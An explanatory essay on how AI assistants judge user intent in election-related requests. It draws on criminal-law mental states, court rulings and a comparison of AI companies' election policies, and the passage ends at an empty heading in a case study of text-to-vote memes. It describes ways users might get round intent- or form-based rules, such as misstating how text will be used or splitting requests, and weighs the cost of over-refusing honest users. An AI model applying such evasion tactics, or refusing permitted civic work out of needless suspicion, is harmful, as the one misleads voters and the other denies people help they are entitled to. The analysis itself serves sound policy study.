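# How AI assistants should infer and weigh user intent in election-related requests

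## The legal mental states and what an assistant can see of them

AI assistants write speeches, make pictures and look up facts for people who take part in elections. Some of this work could also help someone cheat, so the companies that make the assistants train them to refuse certain requests. When a request has both honest and dishonest uses, the refusal often depends on a guess about the user's intent. Criminal lawyers have long had to make similar guesses, and American law has a ranked set of terms for the states of mind involved. These terms help specify which state of mind a refusal rule depends on. They do not settle when an assistant should help, because plenty of conduct that no prosecutor could charge is still bad to assist, and a refusal harms a person far less than a conviction does.

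An assistant might be asked for a realistic photograph of a school polling place on election day, with its doors chained and a printed sign that reads "This polling place is closed". A teacher wants it so her class can practise checking such notices against the county's website. A satirist wants it for a piece about a county that keeps cutting its election budget. A campaign worker needs it for a leaflet against a planned closure. A saboteur plans to post it on the morning of the vote in a part of town that favours the other party. The four differ in what they want, what they believe and what they do afterwards, but they can all type the same words, and the assistant would then have the same grounds for giving each of them the picture.

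### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The standard American definitions come from section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a model for legislatures. Older statutes used words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. The drafters replaced these with four defined terms, ranked from most to least blameworthy. The law review article *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) says these provisions have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code. New Hampshire, for example, included all four terms in its criminal code (New Hampshire General Court, *General Requirements of Culpability*).

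The *Model Penal Code*, as reproduced by UMKC School of Law, says that a person acts with purpose towards a result when it is his "conscious object" to cause it. The saboteur meets this definition because he wants voters to believe the sign and go home. Under the Code, he still has that purpose if his plan is conditional, such as posting the picture only if the race tightens.

A person acts with knowledge of a result if she is aware that it is practically certain to follow, whether or not she wants it. Suppose the campaign worker abandons the leaflet and instead sends just the picture to every phone in the precinct on election morning, with an angry slogan and no mention that the polling place is open. She hopes to rouse her supporters, but she also knows that some of the several thousand recipients are bound to take the sign literally and stay at home, though she would rather they didn't.

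A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The satirist might be reckless if he thought many people might take the picture for news and still posted it without a caption, on an open account, the night before the vote. The risk must be both substantial and unjustifiable, so a small chance of briefly fooling one reader would hardly qualify. Under the Code, a court considers the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person, and the disregard must be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do.

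A negligent person, unlike a reckless one, never notices the risk. The teacher posts the picture on a public class page on the eve of the election and does not realise that parents will share it. She is negligent if she should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and her failure to see it was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. The standard is objective, so it is no defence that she did not think of the risk.

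A person can be in several of these states at once, because the Code applies them to each element of an offence separately. Consider a law against publishing a false statement about a polling place that keeps someone from voting. Its elements are conduct (publishing), a circumstance (the statement is false) and a result (a lost vote). Suppose the campaign worker hears a rumour that a polling place has shut and sends out the picture as a warning without checking with the county. She publishes on purpose. She is reckless about the falsity of the notice if she suspected it might be wrong, and perhaps negligent if she did not. She hopes to prevent lost votes. Whether she acted with intent therefore depends on which element is meant. Where a statute names no mental state for an element, the Code sets recklessness as the minimum, and proof of a more blameworthy state always satisfies a requirement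 for a less blameworthy one.

"Intent" has more than one legal meaning. In the Code, "intentionally" means only "purposely". *Mental States*, a chapter of model jury instructions from the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, defines the word more broadly. Under that definition, a person acts intentionally if she consciously desires a result or knows it is practically certain. The campaign worker who messaged the whole precinct therefore intended the lost votes under the broader definition but not under the Code's. A company rule against content "intended to mislead voters" has the same ambiguity, so whoever applies it has to choose a definition.

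### Motive and wilful blindness

Motive is the further reason for an act, such as money or a wish to warn the public, and the Third Circuit instructions distinguish it from intent. Under those instructions, a good motive alone does not show innocence and a bad one alone does not show guilt, although jurors may use evidence of motive to help work out what the person intended. An activist who posts the fake closure notice to show how easily voters are fooled has a respectable motive, but he also has the purpose of deceiving people, because his demonstration works only if they believe the sign. Payment is an equally poor guide to intent, since an illustrator and a hired saboteur may both work for a fee.

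The distinction matters for assistants because the reasons users give tend to be motives. When the teacher says "It's for a lesson," they explain why they want the picture, but not who will see it, on what day, or what those people will be told about it. These facts are much more relevant to purpose and risk.

Wilful blindness is the deliberate avoidance of facts that would confirm a suspicion. Its leading modern statement is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces. The Court drew two requirements from criminal law. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied everything except the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product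 bore no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that the design was a copy, and he found no patent that stood in the way. The Court held that a jury could still treat Pentalpha as having known of SEB's patent. The traditional rationale is that people who behave like this are as culpable as people who know.

Recklessness is a lower standard than wilful blindness. A reckless person knows of a substantial risk and goes ahead, whereas a wilfully blind person almost knows the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", as too loose. The Model Penal Code treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. It does not require any steps to avoid the truth.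 The Third Circuit instructions do require deliberate avoidance, and they keep the exception for honest belief. Their commentary adds that the avoidance can be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will".

In the polling-place example, a volunteer might tell the campaign worker that her list of closures is almost certainly invented and offer to forward the county's reply. If she believes him, tells him not to forward it, and then asks the assistant for the picture, a jury could find that she knew the notice was false, but the assistant would see only her request for the picture.

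### Why speech offences get special care

Criminal penalties can take away a person's liberty and, in rare cases, their life. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that society therefore mostly reserves them for people who did wrong deliberately, and that prosecutors generally have to prove a culpable state of mind as well as a wrongful act. That argument is weaker when the judgement only decides whether somebody gets a picture. A second argument, specific to speech, applies better to assistants. Its fullest recent statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023).

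From 2014 to 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to C. W., a singer he had never met. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he opened a new account. Some messages were banal, some suggested that he was watching her, and some were hostile ("Staying in cyber life is going to kill you"). She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado charged him under a stalking statute that covers repeated communications if they cause serious emotional distress and would cause it in a reasonable person. He argued that the First Amendment protected his messages because they were not "true threats". The Colorado courts applied an objective test, asking only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and a jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside because the state had not been required to show that he was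 aware others could take his words as threats.

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion accepts that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, not on what the speaker had in mind. The mental-state requirement exists to protect other speakers. People with something lawful to say may keep quiet because they are unsure where the line falls, fear that a court will misjudge them, or dread the expense of a case they would win. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. If the state has to prove a guilty mind, honest speakers have less to fear from a mistake. The majority concedes that, as a result, some people who did threaten others will go free because nobody can prove what they thought. The ACLU welcomed the ruling on similar grounds, arguing that people would be chilled from speaking if they could go to jail for failing to predict how others would take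 their words.

The majority gave three reasons for requiring recklessness rather than a stricter mental state. Each stricter standard would make prosecution harder while presumably adding less protection for speech than the one before. A reckless speaker has done more than make a mistake, because he has accepted a substantial risk of serious harm to someone else. And recklessness was already the standard for defamation of public figures. The majority acknowledged that incitement to disorder requires intent, but explained that incitement is "a hair's-breadth away" from political advocacy, while the speech that borders on threats is mostly less central to politics.

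Seven justices agreed that the judgment could not stand, but they disagreed on the standard. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in an opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) that Justice Neil Gorsuch joined in part, wrote that recklessness was more than enough for a stalking prosecution built on repeated, unwanted contact, and that the Court should have stopped there. For threats in general, she would have required intent, meaning purpose or knowledge. Heated political speech often sounds threatening, and she argued that a recklessness rule would have reversed the outcome of *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Court protected the civil rights leader Charles Evers's speeches during a boycott. She also worried that juries are more likely to misread speakers from the political fringe and from religious or cultural minorities, whose idiom outsiders do not share.

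Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have kept the objective test. She reasoned that a threat does harm whatever the speaker meant, and that the narrow definition of a threat and close attention to context protect honest speakers. Colorado's juries had to consider the wider exchange, the medium, the manner of delivery (anonymous or signed, public or private), the relationship between the parties and the recipient's reaction. She warned that a rule based on the speaker's awareness lets a "devious speaker" simply deny having been aware. She thought the choice of recklessness had no real basis in precedent and should be left to legislatures, which could set a higher standard for crimes and a lower one for civil orders. Thomas wrote separately to object to the majority's reliance on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the source of the defamation rule.

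*Counterman* binds governments, while a private company may refuse any request. The case also concerned threats of violence, and a fake closure notice is not one. But the chilling effect can still occur with an assistant. If it refuses every request that looks suspicious, or if users think they could lose their account over a wrong guess about their intent, the teacher and the satirist have reason to stop asking for anything about polling places. The loss is smaller than in a prosecution, since the teacher can still photograph a real door with a sign taped to it. However, much election material is close to political advocacy, and the majority gave closeness to advocacy as its reason for the stricter rule on incitement.

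Sotomayor and Barrett also disagreed about how reliably context separates honest speech from other speech. For an assistant, that reliability depends on how much context it has.

### What an assistant has to go on

Courts cannot observe intent either. The Third Circuit instructions tell jurors that "one cannot read another person's mind" and that they may infer intent from what the person said, did and failed to do, and from the surrounding circumstances. Jurors may also conclude that someone intended the natural and probable consequences of what he knowingly did, but they don't have to.

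An assistant can see the wording of the request, any reason the user gives and the rest of the conversation. It may also have instructions from an operator (a business that has built a product on the model) and, in some products, a record of earlier use. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, tells Claude to treat an unknown user as a relatively trusted adult member of the public. It discusses a user who asks about overdoses and says she is a nurse, which Claude cannot verify. An operator can instruct Claude to trust what users say about their occupation. A user's statement that a request is for a civics lesson is therefore better evidence on a platform that a school district runs for its staff than in an app open to anyone.

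| | Assistant, when the request arrives | Court, at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The request and the conversation around it | The same, if investigators obtain the logs, plus messages to other people |
| Stated reason | Usually nothing to check it against | Cross-examination, and comparison with other records |
| Setting | Operator instructions, sometimes account history | Witnesses who know the person and the work |
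| Later conduct | None yet | Where and when the picture appeared, with what caption, and who believed it |
| Time | Seconds or minutes | Weeks or months |

The row on later conduct probably matters most. Where the saboteur posted the picture, at what hour and in which neighbourhood would immediately reveal his intent, but he has not yet posted it when he makes the request. Barrett's case for relying on context has the same problem here, because all of Colorado's factors concern a message that somebody has already sent to somebody else.

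An assistant should also be careful about inferring intent from what a user leaves unsaid. The commentary to the Third Circuit instructions discusses *United States v. Waller* (2011), in which the appeals court overturned a conviction because the trial judge had invited jurors to infer intent from statements the defendant did not make, including after his arrest. That rule protects a constitutional right that has no counterpart in a conversation with an assistant, but there is a practical reason for similar caution. People seldom tell software why they want a picture, so a missing explanation does little to distinguish the saboteur from the teacher.

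The advantage courts have over an assistant should not be overstated. In *Counterman*, the prosecution based its case on the messages alone, and the majority remarked that direct evidence of a speaker's state of mind is usually absent. Jurors can err even when they have everything in the right-hand column. An assistant also has some options that a court lacks, because it acts before the harm. It can ask what the picture is for, and Anthropic wants Claude to seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. But the answer may come from the devious speaker Barrett had in mind, and nobody will cross-examine him. The assistant can also change what it makes. A picture with "classroom example" printed across the sign still serves the teacher but is nearly useless to the saboteur, so the assistant doesn't need to work out which of them is asking.

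### The user's intent and the helper's own position

The same four terms apply to whoever supplies the picture as well as to the user, and the two can have different mental states. A saboteur with a good cover story has the purpose of deceiving voters, while the company whose assistant believed him may have been neither reckless nor negligent. A company can also run a serious risk with a product that almost everyone uses innocently. Just Security gives the example of Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. The charge, of which a jury acquitted the company, depended on what Ford's executives knew about the car's design and chose to disregard, not on the drivers' intentions.

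Saying that an assistant "knows" something is shorthand for saying that it had that information when it answered. Legal responsibility would attach to people or to the company, and the Model Penal Code's definition of a person includes corporations where relevant. The company's position also differs from the assistant's because the company sets one rule for all the requests. Suppose that one in a thousand people who ask for the closed polling place is a saboteur. A single request gives little reason for suspicion, but a company that grants ten thousand of them can be practically certain that it has helped some saboteurs, about ten on average. The company knows this but does not want it, and knowledge alone is generally not enough to make a helper criminally liable.

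Deciding whether to keep making the picture is separate from deciding liability, and it doesn't require a finding about anyone's intent. A company could refuse to produce unlabelled photographs of closed polling places in the week of an election because of the harm they can do once they circulate. It would then refuse the teacher as well as the saboteur, and the teacher would have to use a labelled picture or wait a week.

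## What company rules for election requests turn on

A company can write rules about what its users are trying to achieve, or about what they may have the assistant make, whatever their aim. The published election policies contain both kinds, and the difference shows up in ordinary requests. Suppose someone asks for fifty differently worded text messages urging people to turn out on Tuesday and vote for Dana Reyes for county treasurer. Most people asking for this are probably volunteers or campaign staff. A few might plan to change "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" and send the messages to the other side's supporters.

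### OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging

OpenAI restricts campaign work more than Anthropic or Google does. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization activities", meaning efforts to keep people from voting. "Campaigning" alone would cover almost everything a candidate's office does, but OpenAI's help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, narrows the term to creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, including messages that only imply support. Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) contrasts the formal ban with the narrower one OpenAI describes in its election statements.

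The help page bars users from creating or automatically distributing campaign material such as emails, texts, robocalls and social media posts. Users also may not ask the model which voter should get which message, or build a chatbot that talks to voters. Messages written for an individual or a segment of the electorate are prohibited even if a person checks each one before it goes out. But a campaign may use ChatGPT for internal memos, summaries of polling and public records, budgets, event logistics and accessibility work. It may also have the model brainstorm slogans or draft a speech, script or talking points for a person to deliver, even to a large audience.

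OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging applies regardless of what a user knows or intends. It covers all users, not just official campaigns, and a volunteer can break it without knowing it exists, even if her texts are accurate, signed and welcome to everyone who receives them. OpenAI's stated reason is that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI. That reason concerns the effects of the technology, not the honesty of any one campaigner, so the company can ban scaled messaging and still write in its usage policies, "We assume the very best of our users."

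The rule is inexact because OpenAI gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled". OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messages or automates their distribution. Fifty variations on one appeal probably qualify. One text that a user will copy to fifty friends is harder to classify, because the model writes very little and the user does the distributing.

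The bans on election interference and demobilisation appear to depend on the user's purpose, unlike OpenAI's rule on campaign messages. The usage policies do not define either term, but *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company acts when someone "tries to" use its tools to interfere with an election, discourage participation or mislead people about where content came from, and trying implies purpose. In the same statement, OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill in Congress that would prohibit *knowingly* distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. OpenAI thus supports a mental-state requirement in legislation on deception but has none in its own rule on campaign messages. These positions are compatible because a federal ban would put every speaker in the country at legal risk, while OpenAI's rule only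 limits the use of its own products.

OpenAI also has a rule for images that doesn't require judging the user. Since October 2026, it has generated scenes that show election interference or may discourage voting in a cartoon style instead of a photographic one.

### Anthropic's move from campaigning to deception

Anthropic used to have a rule much like OpenAI's, and in some respects broader. Anthropic's *Elections readiness* (2024) describes a policy that barred people from using Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue, to run a targeted campaign, or to solicit votes or contributions. Even a single honest leaflet for a school-board candidate was prohibited. Anthropic dropped the blanket ban the next year. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had found the ban an obstacle to legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing.

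Anthropic kept a prohibition on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" for one more year. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that this prohibition also ended when the current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Privacy rules still limit how a campaign may gather and use personal data, but no rule specifically prohibits tailoring a message to a voter. By contrast, OpenAI treats matching messages to voters as a clear example of what it forbids.

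The election section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now contains five prohibitions, and open campaigning is not among them. Users may not:

- send voters or public officials automated messages at scale that conceal their artificial origin;
- create content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, election authority, campaign or news outlet;
- generate or spread false or misleading political information, including about voting procedures;
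- encourage, glorify or facilitate the disruption of voting, counting or certification;
- create content or engage in behaviour "designed to suppress voter turnout" or discourage legitimate participation, through deception or intimidation.

Only the last of these clearly refers to an aim, and "designed to" is itself ambiguous. It could mean that the user intends to lower turnout, or that the content's evident function is to lower it. The rule also applies only where there is deception or intimidation. An activist who openly calls for an election boycott and gives accurate reasons wants fewer people to vote, but he doesn't deceive or intimidate anyone, so he seems to be within Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's rules are less favourable to him because their ban on demobilisation, as written, has no such limit.

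The prohibition on false political information doesn't specify what a user must know or intend to break it. Under a literal reading, a user breaks it if she repeats a wrong polling date that she took in good faith from a county leaflet, or even if Claude gets the date wrong in a message she asked for. Anthropic seems very unlikely to suspend anyone for either mistake. But the broad wording is useful, because a voter who turns up a day late loses her vote whether the sender lied or made a mistake. A model that follows the rule would correct the date without having to determine why it was wrong.

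The rule on content that "falsely appears" to come from someone else is similar to the objective test for threats that Justice Barrett defended in *Counterman*. Both depend on how the message comes across, not on what the sender meant. The policy that Anthropic replaced in November prohibited political content *designed* to deceive or mislead voters, including synthetic media of political figures. The new rule on undisclosed synthetic media is easier to apply because a reviewer can see whether a label is there, but it also applies to someone who forgot the label.

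Another part of the policy depends much more on the user's purpose. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and that the rules against this were scattered over several sections. Anthropic gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns, political or commercial, which repeatedly refers to users' aims. Users may not create fake personas "in order to mislead people" about who is speaking or how widely a view is held, "intentionally conceal" who is paying for a message, or spread material through seemingly independent sites to hide its common source. A publisher who set up two local news sites so that each could appear to confirm the other's stories would break that last rule, while one who owned both and had merely neglected to mention it on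 either would not obviously do so.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has the most explicit purpose test. It forbids "facilitating misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" only when someone does so "in order to deceive". The same phrase qualifies the rules on impersonation, on claims of expertise and on passing off generated content as purely human work. A user who is reckless about a polling date seems to fall outside the rule, since she isn't aiming to deceive people. A user who knows that some readers will be misled may also fall outside it if she would prefer that they weren't.

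Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. The first group depends on why someone is asking, so purpose can count in a user's favour as well as against her. The policy has no general ban on campaign messages.

Much less is available for Meta and xAI. When Bernard compared the companies in June 2026, Meta's election statement covered advertising labels, influence campaigns and the security of public figures' accounts, but described no safeguards for the Meta AI assistant or the Llama models. Llama's acceptable use policy does prohibit the "creation or promotion of disinformation". That word usually means falsehoods spread deliberately, so the ban probably covers only users who intend to deceive or at least know the content is false. Bernard found no clear election policies at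 xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, and cited a *San Francisco Standard* report that its model would readily endorse candidates. He wrote that Perplexity, an AI search company, prohibits use for political campaigns.

The companies also differ in how sure they have to be of a violation before they act against an account, which is a separate question from what the user must have intended. Rijo noticed that Anthropic's policy used to provide for sanctions "if we learn" of a violation and now does so "if we suspect" one. The new text also adds warnings and limits on use as milder responses. According to the enforcement page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, automated systems and human reviewers look for behaviour that suggests misuse. Google notifies users once it has confirmed a violation, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold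 access where it "reasonably" believes this necessary. Both Google and OpenAI offer appeals.

A strict definition of the offence protects users less if a company can act with little certainty. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer need only suspect that a user intentionally hid a sponsor. The volunteer who runs a slightly odd-looking campaign for Reyes might get a warning on evidence that would not persuade a jury. Anthropic does tell users separately that a blocked output does not in itself indicate a violation.

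### How the models are told to read intent

Companies write usage policies for their customers, but the model also needs guidance on how to respond to requests. The guidance from Anthropic and OpenAI relies less on judging the individual user's intent than the wording of some of their policies might suggest.

Because Claude can rarely check who is writing, Anthropic's constitution recommends imagining all the people who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and asking which way of responding would be best across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to hurt others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is slight or the benefit to the other senders is large.

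If a thousand people asked Claude for the Reyes texts, nearly all would probably want to win a county election legally. A few might plan to change the day given in the texts, or to send so many that people get annoyed with Reyes and stay home. Claude's help would add almost nothing to what these few could do anyway, since the first plan only requires changing one word. For the volunteers, Claude's help would save an evening's work. Claude should write the texts, and it doesn't need to determine which of these people is asking.

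The request might instead be for fifty texts telling voters in precincts favouring Reyes's opponent that the election has moved to Wednesday. Very few honest people would make that request without an explanation, and a vote lost this way cannot be restored after the election. The assistant's best policy for everyone who sends it is to refuse or give the correct date. It could still give a labelled example to a teacher preparing a lesson on election fraud.

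Intent still matters in this exercise. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the likely reasons behind a request along with the severity and reversibility of the harm, the number of people affected, and how much its help adds to what is freely available. Signs of harmful intent in the conversation can also be a reason to refuse something Claude would otherwise do. If a user says she wants the Reyes texts so that she can change the date, Claude no longer needs to infer her intent from the thousand people who might send the same message. Without such signs, the exercise replaces a question about one person's intent with an estimate about everyone who might send that message. That estimate can also be wrong, because Claude has no record of who asks for campaign texts and the answer depends on how it describes the message. "Fifty texts for a candidate" would suggest a different group of people than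 "fifty texts from an account created this morning."

The many-senders exercise also lets Claude turn down someone it believes to be honest, because the answer would be too dangerous in the hands of a few others who might ask the same thing. If the rule were about the individual's purpose, a refusal would imply that the assistant thinks badly of the person asking.

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the first version, from May 2024, models should assume by default that users have the best intentions. In one example, a model should decline to give shoplifting tips to someone who wants to get away with it, but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could claim to own a shop. If the user lies, the responsibility is largely the user's. A 2025 version covered users who reveal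 bad intentions. If a user asks how to steal a car and then how to hot-wire one, the model should interpret the second question in light of the first, although it might have answered the second if the user had asked only that.

The model takes a harmful purpose into account once the user discloses it, but does not assume one when the user gives no reason for the request. The obvious weakness of this rule is that it works best against people who reveal their plans. For political persuasion, the 2025 text used a different criterion, which depended more on the intended audience than on the user's sincerity. A model could write a persuasive piece for a general audience but not one tailored to a particular person or demographic group.

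### Judging the answer instead of the person

OpenAI's researchers addressed this weakness in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025), a paper that accompanied the release of GPT-5. They described how companies had been training models to classify requests as harmful or harmless, then either decline or answer in full. This works tolerably when the request makes its purpose plain, but badly for dual-use requests, where the same information serves innocent and harmful ends. The model could refuse an innocent user over a suspicious phrase, or give every detail to a malicious user who phrased the question blandly.

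"Safe-completion" training focuses on whether the model's response is safe rather than whether the user's request is. One score measures how helpful an answer is, and another measures whether its content stays within the safety policy. The two are multiplied, so an answer that scores zero for safety earns nothing, however useful it is. The model can still earn a reward by giving general information without the dangerous specifics, or by explaining why it won't go further and suggesting an alternative, so it doesn't have to decide whether the user is lying. The researchers reported that models trained this way were safer on dual-use requests and more helpful than models trained to refuse, and that their remaining mistakes were less severe.

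Judging a response only by its text works better for chemistry than for elections. A description of how to make a poison is less dangerous without the quantities and reaction conditions, whoever reads it. The harm from a campaign message often depends on how the message is used. "Vote for Dana Reyes on Tuesday" is harmless as text, and a model cannot tell from the wording whether her supporters will send it openly or a hidden sponsor will send it under the names of fifty invented neighbours.

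Some election harms are visible in the output, though. A model can check a polling date, detect that a message carries an election office's name, or label a picture. OpenAI's cartoon-style images follow a similar idea, but as a product safeguard rather than a training method.

### Fifty texts under each rule

The outcome of the Reyes request depends on the company and on small changes to the facts. In the table, "mistaken" means the user unknowingly has the wrong election day, and "deliberate" means she changed it to make people miss the vote. The entries follow the wording of the policies, but a model might behave differently in practice.

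| Company | Accurate texts, openly from the campaign | Mistaken day | Deliberate wrong day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably barred as scaled campaign messaging | Probably barred, for the same reason | Barred as election interference as well |
| Anthropic | Allowed, unless they conceal an automated origin | Barred as false voting information | Barred on that ground and as suppression of turnout |
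| Google | Allowed | Apparently allowed, since nobody aims to deceive | Barred |
| Meta's Llama | No stated rule against it | Probably allowed | Barred as disinformation |
| xAI | No clear election rule | No clear election rule | No clear election rule |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) supports the reading in its first column. When the company tests whether Claude follows the election rules, it includes requests to create campaign content among the legitimate ones Claude should help with. The phrase "conceal their artificial origin" is still somewhat unclear. If the volunteer reads the fifty texts, edits them and sends them from her own phone, it would be odd to call them automated. If she connects Claude to a texting service that writes to twenty thousand voters as "Jen from down the road", the rule clearly applies. It is less clear whether the rule applies if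 Claude writes the texts and a service sends them under the campaign's name without mentioning AI. The policy doesn't specify whether leaving something out counts as concealing it, which is a familiar question in law.

Google's result for the mistaken day is the least satisfactory in the table. The sender meant no harm, so a rule designed to identify wrongdoers has no reason to apply to her, but the assistant would be helping to give fifty people the wrong date. Google's models are free to correct the error for the sake of accuracy, but the policy doesn't require the user to correct it.

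### The case for rules about intent

The main advantage of an intent-based rule is that it doesn't restrict honest people. A campaign for county treasurer may be run by just the candidate and her brother. Help with fifty texts would benefit her more than a Senate campaign that employs writers, and a rule against deception would allow it. The history of Anthropic's policy gives this some support, since the company tried a broad ban, heard that it interfered with legitimate work, and narrowed it twice.

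Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, while requests that broke its election rules appeared in about 0.002%. If the two percentages share a denominator, about one election conversation in 250 contained a violation. But most of the others were probably questions about candidates and voting, which no company forbids, so the ratio does not show how many requests for campaign messages are dishonest. A saboteur with a convincing cover story would also look like an ordinary volunteer in this kind of analysis.

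The main weakness of relying on intent is that the person the rule is aimed at has the strongest reason to lie, and the assistant can seldom check at the moment of the request. If it believes everyone, the rule stops only the careless. If it grows suspicious, it starts refusing people who write clumsily, have unusual politics or do not explain themselves. Justice Sotomayor had a similar worry about juries and speakers from outside the mainstream. In an election, it is especially awkward for a company to decide that one party's message is sincere and the other's is a trick. Bernard observed that people on the right already accuse AI companies' models of bias against conservatives.

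Intent-based rules also don't address harms that nobody intends. Suppose every campaign in a state uses an assistant to send each voter a stream of accurate messages tuned to that voter's fears, and each campaign wants only to win. Voters might still come to trust political messages less, or start ignoring everything on their phones, including a reminder about a changed polling place. Checking whether individual campaigners are honest would not address this risk. It is uncertain whether the harm would occur, but the risk could justify OpenAI's wish to give society time to adapt.

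### The case for rules about form

Under a form-based rule, the saboteur gains nothing by posing as a volunteer, because the volunteer would not get the fifty texts either. The rule also treats the parties alike, and refusing a request under it does not imply that the user has bad intentions. A campaign manager can read OpenAI's two lists and know fairly well what her staff may do, without guessing how their tone will affect the answer. These are considerable advantages for a company that handles a very large number of requests and knows little about the people making them.

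A user can still get around the rule by lying. OpenAI allows scripts and talking points that a person will deliver, but the assistant can't know in advance whether a person will deliver them. The volunteer doesn't have to lie about her aims, only about how she will use the text. She can ask for fifty short phone bank scripts and paste them into a texting service, though fifty differently worded scripts, each the length of a text message, would at least look strange. She can also ask for one text at a time, so that each request resembles the everyday writing that OpenAI permits.

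The larger drawback is that honest people lose help. OpenAI's rule blocks accurate, signed texts for Reyes because they share a feature with some harmful campaigns, and the loss is probably greatest for candidates who cannot pay for writers. The rule may not prevent much, since both the volunteer and the saboteur can take the same request to an assistant that allows it. Scale alone is also a poor sign of deception. One convincing notice in the name of the county clerk could do more damage than fifty cheerful appeals, which is why OpenAI separately bans interference and impersonation.

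The strength of each approach therefore depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If OpenAI is right that large volumes of AI-written persuasion are themselves a risk, limiting volume addresses that risk directly, and the volunteer's good faith doesn't matter. If the concern is that voters will be deceived, a limit on volume blocks much honest work and misses a single forged notice. For false voting information, Anthropic's rule seems better than a test of scale or Google's test of purpose, because the assistant can look up the election date and correct a wrong one for every user, honest or not.

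## The text-to-vote memes: working out intent from circumstances

In January 2021, federal prosecutors charged Douglass Mackey over three images he had shared on Twitter during the 2016 presidential campaign. The images told Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. This was false voting information, meaning an untrue statement about when, where, how or whether a person can vote. Mackey did not deny posting the images, so the trial was largely about his state of mind. The jurors read his tweets and other people's private messages and heard him testify, which gave them far more evidence than an assistant has when a request arrives. They convicted him, but an appeals court later ordered his acquittal.

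### The posts and the prosecution

Mackey tweeted as "Ricky Vaughn" and had about 51,000 followers. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Mackey* (2025), he posted a picture on 1 November 2016, a week before the election, telling people to avoid the line and vote from home by texting "Hillary" to 59925. Shortly after midnight he posted a similar picture in Spanish, and on 2 November he retweeted a third from an account called nia4_trump. The English picture showed a black woman in front of an "African Americans for Hillary" sign. Its small print, quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Social Media Influencer Douglass Mackey Sentenced after Conviction for Election Interference*, said that voting by text was not available in Guam, Puerto Rico, Alaska or Hawaii, and that Clinton's campaign had paid for the message.

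About 5,000 people texted "Hillary" to the number. The Clinton campaign had already warned about similar images, and by 2 November the company that controlled the number was automatically replying that the advertisement did not come from the campaign. About 98% of the people who texted received this reply. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's tweets had tricked anyone into not voting. The 5,000 figure doesn't show how many people he fooled, because some may have texted out of curiosity after the story reached the news, and others may have seen the number in images posted by other people.

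The prosecutors used section 241 of the federal criminal code, which dates from 1870 and was a response to the Ku Klux Klan. Under this law, two or more people commit a crime if they conspire to "injure" anyone in the exercise of a constitutional right. Jurecic (2024), in *Does a Civil Rights Law Prohibit Lies About Voting?*, wrote that this was apparently the first time the Justice Department had used it against election disinformation. Because the law covers only conspiracies, Mackey would not have broken it by acting alone, even if he had wanted to stop people voting. The prosecutors therefore had to prove that he had knowingly agreed with others to do so.

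The jurors told the judge they could not reach a unanimous decision, and she asked them to keep trying. They found Mackey guilty on 31 March 2023, and in October the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. On 9 July 2025 the appeals court reversed the conviction.

### What the appeals court decided

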